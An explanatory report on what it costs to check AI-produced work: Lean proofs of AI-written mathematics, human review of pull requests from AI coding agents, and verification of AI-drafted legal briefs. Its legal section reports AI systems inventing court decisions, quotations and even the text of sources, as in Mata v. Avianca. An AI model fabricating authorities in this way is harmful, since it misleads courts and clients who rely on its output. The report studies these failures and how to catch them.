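| Each number the same number of times as in the input | A correct sort | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

In each of the first three rows, a program could be wrong even if a computer has checked a flawless proof that it meets its specification. The shop could make the same mistake with its invoices. If its specification requires only that the dates be in order, and text is sorted alphabetically, then code that puts December before November provably meets the specification. A specification that covers only the order of the results also allows a program that takes a week to sort them.

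### What a proof costs

Mathematicians have the best recent figures on how much work such proofs take, because they use the same tools to check theorems. The most popular tool is Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. Thomas Hales led an earlier project to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of proof.

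AI has made writing formal proofs much faster. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had written in 11 days. It runs to 13 million lines, or more than a million lines a day, while the Kepler project averaged about 25,000 lines per work-year. This comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, because AI-written proofs can be far longer than they need to be. The company Math Inc. produced one about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that was later cut from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. New proofs can also use the checked results that people had already built up in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which now has nearly 300,000 theorems.

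Individuals can now produce proofs that once needed a large project. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

Some software teams use the same tools. Lean's website lists a July 2026 report from Microsoft Research on using Lean to verify cryptographic code in SymCrypt, which Microsoft runs in its products. But a fast proof of a theorem does not guarantee an equally fast proof of a program, because people may not have settled what the program should do. A shop may still be deciding how its invoice page should work, whereas mathematicians agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem says long before anyone proved it.

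### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician may need days or weeks to check one such paper by hand. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code.

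OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and that the other two relied on the same construction. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign. The proof checker Lean would normally catch it, because the step that depends on the sign would no longer follow.

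None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which is only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a randomly placed mistake would more likely than not have been in a paper without it. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the checked papers, but how much to trust them depends on exactly what Lean has checked.

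Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, lists four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it: whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, on an AI-written website, quotes all four.

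### Does the statement match?

Only a person can settle whether the Lean code states the theorem that the paper claims. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any power n of at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the statement Anthropic proved requires a, b and c to be greater than zero.

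That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper is more dangerous. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published the code before finishing it. A reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

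In good cases, checking a statement takes much less reading than checking a proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that an earlier OpenAI release listed its twelve main results and where each appears in the code, so a checker had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

In bad cases, the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code contain the crucial definitions, and when Xena published the post, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

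Xena considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. If a mistake had dropped a group from the list, the theorem that the list is complete would be false, and no proof should exist. But if a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the list would still be complete and the proof could still succeed.

### Can the proof be trusted?

Most of the remaining questions can be settled by computer, though somebody has to run the checks. Compiling can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also kept the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because unfamiliar AI-written code could in theory delete files.

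A Lean proof can compile and still have a hole in it. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step for later, and an added axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, could assume the very thing to be proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks for such problems. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends the strictest check, a tool called comparator, for that category.

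Proof checkers can have bugs that let false proofs through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the part that verifies proofs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the bug was fixed one hour after another user isolated and reported it. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of a different bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, concludes that a second checker is still worthwhile because a false proof would have to get past two separate bugs, but that users need to keep both checkers up to date.

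Many of the papers in OpenAI's release had not yet been checked against all four questions when Xena published its post in November, though Buzzard had no reason to think that any would fail.

A Lean proof does not establish that the written proof it is based on is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and finds that the two do not correspond. An AI told to produce a Lean proof can succeed by repairing or replacing a faulty step in the original. The theorem is still proved, which is enough for someone who only wants to use the result, but anyone who wants to learn the written proof's method or apply one of its steps to another problem has to check the relevant steps separately. Asher found similar differences between Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem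 and the papers it draws on, though none that established an error in either.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is even harder than determining whether any given program halts, which no computer can do for all programs. No program can therefore translate all possible texts perfectly, but an author can still state one theorem clearly, and a reader can still check it.

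### Is the specification as hard as the code?

The usual objection to formal verification is that somebody has to write the specification, which can take as much work as writing the code. It probably would for the invoice page, because a full specification would have to describe the layout, what to do with cancelled orders, how the page behaves on a phone, and much else that the shop would rather decide by looking at a draft. The Qwen Team's point about intentions applies here too, since the shop may discover what it wants only when it sees something it doesn't want. Having an AI write the proof would not remove any of this work.

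Some specifications are far shorter than the programs or proofs written to meet them. A specification for sorting needs only two clauses, however complicated the sorting method. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a few lines, while its Lean proof takes 13 million. When AI writes the long part and a computer checks it, people only have to read the short part. If the AI later writes a faster version of the program, the same specification still applies.

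Formal proof best suits small components with a stable purpose that many people rely on. Cryptographic code is a good candidate because a published standard usually defines what it should compute, and a single mistake can expose every user. Formal proof takes less work when it can draw on a library of definitions that experts have already checked. The Hodge conjecture lacks such a library, so formalising it takes more work.

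AI can also draft specifications, but a person then has to check that the draft describes what they want, and an AI that used the wrong meaning of "date" in the code may repeat the mistake in the specification. A draft can be tested by checking whether incorrect programs satisfy it. If a program that returns an empty list does, the specification is missing a requirement. This test takes little effort, but it finds only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for.

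A specification doesn't have to cover everything. A shop could prove that its software never shows one customer another customer's invoice, a requirement that takes one sentence to state and would be expensive to get wrong. It could then use tests to check the order of the invoices and have someone open the page to check the layout.

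## What review costs software teams

Most software teams require a second programmer to approve a change before it is merged into the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, a reviewer comments on it, and the author revises it until the reviewer is satisfied. AI coding agents, which can write and submit a whole change with little supervision, have greatly increased the number of pull requests. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that such pull requests rose from 17 percent to more than 40 percent of the total.

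### How much more review AI-written changes need

Google's tools record which parts of a code change a person typed and which an AI system generated, so the company can compare AI-written and human-written changes. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used these records to study 3.52 million changes submitted between April 2025 and April 2026 in many programming languages, focusing on C++. Reviewers opened 1.92 times as many blocking threads (comments that the author must resolve before submitting the change) on AI-generated C++ changes as on human-written ones. The AI-generated changes also took 1.19 times as long to merge.

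These ratios do not adjust for the size of each change. The median AI-generated change had 89 lines and the median human-written one had 33, so reviewers would have opened about 2.7 times as many threads if threads grew in proportion to length. The study therefore does not show that AI code draws more objections per line, but reviewers still have to deal with the extra threads.

Chen and Stratton (2026), economists at Harvard, measured the effect of coding agents on whole firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted agents at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared how each firm changed after adoption with how firms without agents changed over the same period. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences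 design, removes trends that affect all firms equally, but it assumes that the adopting firms would otherwise have changed like the rest.

The November 2026 version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. The software writer Chris Woodruff summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Outcome | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
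|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, of borderline statistical significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

An issue is a piece of work, such as a new feature, that a team lists in its planning software, and it counts as resolved when the finished code goes live. Firms resolved about 16 percent fewer issues per pull request after adopting agents. An earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper, from August, used data up to March. It found a smaller rise in pull requests, of 23 percent, and ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved issues. The later estimates may be higher because the tools improved or because firms learned to use them, but the set of firms also changed.

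The delay can grow faster than the number of changes because changes wait in a queue. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle ten changes a day and receive six, at irregular times. By a standard formula from queueing theory, a change takes an average of 1/(10 − 6) of a day, or a quarter of a day, to get through review. If the number arriving rises by a third, to eight a day, the average doubles to 1/(10 − 8), or half a day.

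The delay rose by less than this at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, perhaps because the firms moved people into reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Hiring more reviewers may not help much at first, because new employees don't know the code, while in 82.8 percent of reviews the reviewer already knew it.

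### When reviewers cannot keep up

A firm can also accept more changes without a person reading them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer and did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

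The company roughly reached its target. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that each developer's own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, and they cannot tell how much of the rest is due to AI. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting work into smaller pieces.

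The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a substantive review, meaning at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

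Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the change. A silent approval may mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or it may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than it needs, and the records look the same in both cases. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled.

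### Does review get more thorough or thinner?

The two studies seem to disagree. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, while a study by He and colleagues found that a much smaller share of changes got a substantive review. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it properly, but he withdrew the claim after seeing Chen and Stratton's figures.

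The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. At the company in He and colleagues' study, 39 of every 100 pull requests used to get a substantive review. For every 100 it used to receive, the company now receives 310, of which about 65 get one. Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Chen and Stratton measured the average number of comments per change, which can rise even if more changes get no comments, as long as the others get enough. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month.

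The firms also faced different amounts of extra work. Chen and Stratton's firms had about 36 percent more pull requests and put about 43 percent more labour into reviewing them. The company with the target had three times as many pull requests and half as many reviewers per request. Its target counted merged changes and did not measure how careful the reviews were, and the company eventually began having AI review some changes and approving them automatically. Most of Chen and Stratton's firms had AI review tools too, but people still did most of the reviewing. Woodruff suggests that firms willing to pay for software like Jellyfish's may also be more disciplined than most.

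Reviews may be becoming less thorough for reasons unrelated to a team's own use of agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers on 103 open-source projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers on projects without agents. Chen and Stratton's method removes a general trend of this kind. He and colleagues, however, compare one company's review coverage with its own past, so some of the decline they report might have happened anyway.

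The most likely explanation is that review stays thorough when the extra volume is modest and the firm gives reviewers time to read it, but becomes less thorough when there is more than reviewers can keep up with. The evidence for that decline comes mainly from one company, which had an unusually ambitious target and unlimited AI budgets.

### Bugs, incidents and maintainability

Thinner review would matter less if the code were just as good. At the company with the target, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. At Google, the revert rate for AI-generated C++ was typically about 10% lower than for human-written code. Together with Chen and Stratton's finding on bug reports, these figures are decent evidence that AI agents did not cause a sudden collapse in quality.

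The total number of faults can rise even if the share of changes that are faulty stays the same. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI use had raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. The additional good changes released alongside a fault do not help a customer who runs into it.

Counts of reverts also leave out faults that a team fixes with a further change. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents with 5,044 by people in the same open-source projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. For example, if 10 percent of human changes needed a fix, about 15 percent of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6 percent of the fixes to agents' changes, which saves people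 from writing them, but someone still has to check each fix.

Neither Chen and Stratton nor He and colleagues measured incidents, such as outages and data leaks. A misplaced button and a lost payment each add one to a count of bug reports, but one serious incident can cost more than hundreds of small bugs. Chen and Stratton did interview 21 people, including an engineer who described outages caused by AI-written code. After those outages, the engineer's company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

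The two studies also did not measure maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change the code later. In one experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. But an earlier study by the same team, which they also cite, found that open-source projects became more complex after adopting the AI editor Cursor. Poor maintainability may take years to show up, and a reviewer who approves a change without understanding it will be less able to fix it.

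Some costs appear only when the code runs. Over the year of the Google study, computing power use grew about 5 percent more, and memory use about 8 percent more, for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people. Nobody has a reason to revert code that works, but the extra usage is expensive at Google's scale. Some of it may be avoidable. When the researchers gave an AI system specific feedback about inefficient patterns, its code produced 11.1 percent fewer of the targeted warnings.

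### From more code to more software

Early evidence cast doubt on whether AI made programmers faster. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster (Dubach 2026, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*). METR's follow-up in February 2026 pointed to a speedup, but the evidence was weak because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The original result is now mainly of historical interest. It may still be relevant to older code, since a study by He and colleagues found a 44 percent gain in projects started since 2022 but a statistically insignificant 12 percent gain in older ones.

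Later studies leave little doubt that programmers using AI write more code, but they raise more doubt about whether users get correspondingly more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared adopters with similar developers. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits, or saved code changes, by 180 percent. The number of projects rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases, or versions published for people to use, rose by 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not.

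Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI cannot easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a very high one that either could do the other's job. A standard formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25, here giving both inputs equal weight for simplicity, is

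output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If AI effort rises to 2.8, an increase of 180 percent, output rises by only 24 percent. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26 percent. At that point human effort is nearly all that matters. With AI effort at 2.8, another 10 percent of human effort raises output by more than 9 percent.

Besides reviewing code, people have to decide what to build, talk to customers, and get the product past security and legal checks. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions and compliance among the old bottlenecks. It also cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who said that writing code rarely slowed the team down any more, but verification, code review and security did.

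Chen and Stratton use a model to estimate how much software teams would gain from faster review. If review keeps improving at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. Such a long projection depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and the gap between the two figures matters more than either figure.

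Woodruff worries that this gap will tempt managers to weaken review. A firm can speed up review by making changes smaller and tests better, or by approving more changes automatically, and managers will see a shorter approval time either way. Woodruff also interprets the gap between pull requests and resolved issues as a sign that reviewers are catching bad code. That may be partly true, but teams may also be splitting work that once took one pull request into several, or writing code for unfinished features.

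### A weekly budget for a team of ten

This budget shows what these findings could mean for a team of ten developers. The numbers of pull requests per developer, their median lengths and the shares reviewed come from He and colleagues' study. The review times are invented: 20 minutes for a careful review of a 35-line change, 35 minutes for a careful review of a 61-line change, and five minutes for a silent approval.

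| Per week | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 49 | 102 |
| Hours to review every one carefully | 16 | 60 |
| Hours spent if the team reviews the same shares as the company did | 8 | 16 |
| Pull requests that no person reviews | 5 | 33 |

The number of pull requests doubles and each one is longer, so reviewing everything carefully takes more than three and a half times as long as before. If the team behaves like the company, it spends twice as long on review as it used to and still leaves 33 changes a week unread.

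Sixty hours is 15 percent of the team's 400 working hours, which seems manageable if AI has freed up time once spent writing code. But the work will probably be spread unevenly. If only three of the ten know the code well enough to review it carefully, each of them will spend about 20 hours a week on review, up from about five. The team is likely to need the same people for design decisions and difficult bugs. Teaching the others the code would spread the load, but it would also take time from those three.

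The budget also shows that the cost of a change has moved from writing it to checking it. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, or about $2,000 a week for a team of ten. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, reviewing every change carefully would cost about $6,000 a week, three times as much as generating the code.

Whether a review is worth paying for depends on the change. A 35-minute review costs about $58. Suppose that one change in ten contains a consequential error and that a careful reviewer catches 60 percent of these errors. By the rule given earlier, the review pays for itself if missing an error costs at least $970 more than fixing it. A fault in the payment system could easily cost that much, but one in a chart that only the team uses probably would not.

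The team could also reduce the number of changes it has to read. Some open-source projects do this by refusing all AI submissions. A company that wants to keep using agents could instead limit how many unreviewed changes each developer may have. With a limit of two, the ten developers would have at most 20 changes in the queue, and a developer who reached the limit would have a reason to review a colleague's change before asking an agent for another.

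## Checking text against its sources

A programmer can run a program to see what it does, but someone checking a factual document, such as a legal brief, has to compare each claim with material outside the document and then judge whether the claims support the conclusion.

### Six steps

Suppose an AI system has drafted a brief for a warehouse worker suing a former employer for unpaid overtime. A full check of the brief has six steps.

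1. Split the text into claims. The sentence "the employer kept no records, so the court may accept the worker's estimate of 12 hours a week" contains one claim about the records, one about the law and one about the hours. Each needs its own evidence.
2. Confirm that each source exists, by looking up the cited decision in a court database.
3. Confirm that the source says what the brief claims, by reading the cited page and enough of the rest to understand it.
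4. Recompute the figures. The brief asks for $18,240, which is 38 weeks of 12 hours at $40 an hour. The multiplication is right, but if the law entitles the worker to time and a half for overtime, the figure should be $27,360.
5. Check the inference. Every cited decision may really say that a court can accept a worker's estimate when the employer kept no records, but that is no help if this employer did keep them.
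6. Look for what the brief left out, such as a recent decision that went the other way.

Each step usually takes longer per item than the one before, because the checker has to consult more material. Splitting the text requires only the brief, and a lookup requires one entry in an index. Confirming a claim means reading pages of a decision, and recomputing a figure means going back to the payslips and the law on overtime. To judge an inference, the checker has to consider the facts and several decisions together. To find an omission, the checker may have to search all the material, because the missing point could be anywhere in it.

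Software is best at the early steps for the same reason. A computer can compare a citation with a list almost instantly, and the free lookup service that Hicks describes lists more than 18 million citations. Software can't check a brief for missing arguments this way, because there is no list of the arguments that a particular brief should have made.

### A page with ten citations

The minutes in this table are illustrative. They are for an experienced lawyer checking one page of the brief, which cites ten decisions, contains two calculated figures and makes two arguments.

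| Step | Items | Minutes per item | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | 12 claims | 0.25 | 3 |
| Confirm that the sources exist | 10 citations | 0.5 | 5 |
| Confirm what they say | 10 citations | 6 | 60 |
| Recompute the figures | 2 figures | 8 | 16 |
| Check the inferences | 2 arguments | 15 | 30 |
| Look for omissions | 1 page | 60 | 60 |
| All steps | | | 174 |

Looking up the page's ten decisions in the database takes a lawyer five minutes. If all ten are there, the rest of the check takes another 166 minutes. The lookups should come first, because one invented decision is a good reason to redo the page before reading the other nine.

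A lawyer who writes a page without AI does much of the checking while writing, since it is hard to summarise a decision honestly without reading it. An AI draft therefore saves less time than the difference in drafting time suggests.

### Fake cases in court

Court filings are the best public evidence of what happens when people skip these steps, because opponents have a motive to check and judges explain their findings in writing. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which Hicks cites, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material (a "hallucination"). It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

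In *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), an early example, lawyers in New York cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Checking a citation therefore requires finding the source independently, because an AI system that invents a citation can also invent the source's text.

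The database had 116 cases when Willison (2025) wrote about it in May 2025. It had 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). It had 2,334 when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

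Growth may have slowed. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Of the 2,203 cases that *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) counted in October, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. The database had only 712 cases when 2025 ended, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older ones since. Another 59 cases would bring the third quarter level with the second quarter's current count.

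Invented citations were the most common type of error in the database up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. One filing can contain several types of error. For *Mata*, Charlotin records ten invented cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

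The ranking probably understates misrepresentation, because a judge can expose an invented case with a lookup but has to read a real one to see that it was misrepresented. The mix of errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

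### Why the database gives no error rate

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many errors the courts missed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This ratio is a poor measure of AI's reliability, because many of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI-written filing, and courts do not write about invented decisions they fail to notice.

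Comparisons within the database have the same weakness. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. These counts do not show that people without lawyers make more mistakes per filing, because they may use AI more often. The data also cannot support a ranking of AI products, because 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT appears most often in the rest, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most.

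Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The database is consistent with that view, but it doesn't rule out a much larger number of errors that nobody caught.

### How often AI gets citations wrong

Experiments can measure error rates because researchers know how many answers they collected. The most widely cited figures are for research tools that legal publishers sell. These tools search a database of real law and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh 2025) reports that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The study's 2024 preprint found that Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI research tool 42 percent.

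Those figures are now out of date. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* points out that the study was already behind the technology when it came out, and that today's tools are much better. Their output still needs checking, however. beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

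In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in the resulting documents and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate was around 25 percent for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, and then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

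If errors are independent, the chance that a page with ten citations contains at least one hallucinated citation is 12 percent at the lowest of these rates and 49 percent at GPT-5.1's. These figures exclude citations to real cases that do not support the claim. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a lawyer would have more cases to look up and recognise fewer of them. All eight versions date from before 2026, so these rates do not contradict Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline.

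The rates for ChatGPT and for the publishers' tools are not comparable, because one is a share of citations and the other a share of answers. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its own benchmark, CoCoBench, separates invented authorities from missing citations, faulty reasoning and claims attributed to the wrong source. A buyer needs a separate rate for each type of error, because an invented authority takes seconds to find and a misattributed claim takes minutes. Ideally, someone who does not sell the product would measure these rates.

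NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* observes that lawyers distorted the meaning of real cases long before AI. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* summarises a comparison of lawyers with three legal AI products and ChatGPT. The results suggest that AI can do legal research at least as accurately as lawyers. A tool could be that accurate and still make too many errors for a brief that nobody checks.

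### What software can catch

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether AI models can confirm that a source supports a claim. Verma introduced different kinds of errors into real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. When the cited case was replaced with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught between 93 and 100 percent of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it discussed the right topic, even though it did not support the claim.

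GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, one of the better checkers for briefs, caught 82 percent of wrong page numbers but also flagged 14.4 percent of good citations. Suppose one of the ten citations on the overtime page has the wrong page number. The model would flag about two citations on average, including false alarms. A lawyer who read only those would save about 47 of the 60 minutes but have an 18 percent chance of missing the error.

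Verma's test may somewhat understate the models' accuracy. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the intended answers 84 to 88 percent of the time, so some pages counted as wrong may support the claim. Newer models may also do better, though the newer or larger model did not always score higher in this test.

Liu and colleagues gave AI checkers access to search tools and planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors, including 95.2 percent of altered quotations and 83.2 percent of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers. About 60 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught only 62.8 percent of the errors, but only about 25 percent of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test set contained an error. In a brief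 with fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

Some of the errors came from missing records. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in the free database CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter. For many decisions, only paid services such as Westlaw and LexisNexis have the official page numbers, so a worker who sues without a lawyer may be unable to afford the second and third steps. Canada makes this easier by putting judgments from all its courts in one free database, CanLII.

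### How a real citation can mislead

A citation can be genuine and still fail to support the argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. The overtime brief might quote a judge who disagreed with the majority, or a court in another state that applied a different law. It might cite a decision that let a similar lawsuit go ahead, even though the court only assumed at that stage that the worker's account was true.

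A quick check may make a bad citation look more credible. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a citator check, and that a skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. A name search can also mislead, because *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases ChatGPT invented for *Mata*, now appears by name in the real decision that exposed it. The checker should look up the reference number and confirm that it leads to a decision with the right name.

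Lawyers sometimes correct an obvious error in a filing but leave a more serious one. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026. After learning that quotations in a filing did not exist, a lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. Fixing the filing would have required reading the decisions. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that already had a written policy on AI and had given training to over 200 of its staff. The lawyer had to pay $2,500.

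### Outputs that are easier to check

An AI system can make the third step faster by giving an exact quotation, the page number and a link to the passage. Verma shows a real filing that attributed the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to a genuine decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The idea fits the general principles discussed in that litigation, so a knowledgeable reader might accept it. But because the filing quoted the sentence instead of paraphrasing it, a text search would quickly show that the decision does not contain it.

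If quotations and links halved the time to confirm each citation, they would save 30 minutes on the page with ten citations. The link should open the passage in context, because a quotation that leaves out the opening words "The employer argues that" can make the employer's argument look like the court's own view.

Users still need to read the source behind a linked citation, whatever the seller promises. LexisNexis once advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and LLRX found that the company later changed the wording to "trustworthy". One lawyer who told a court about relying on the original promise was fined $3,500.

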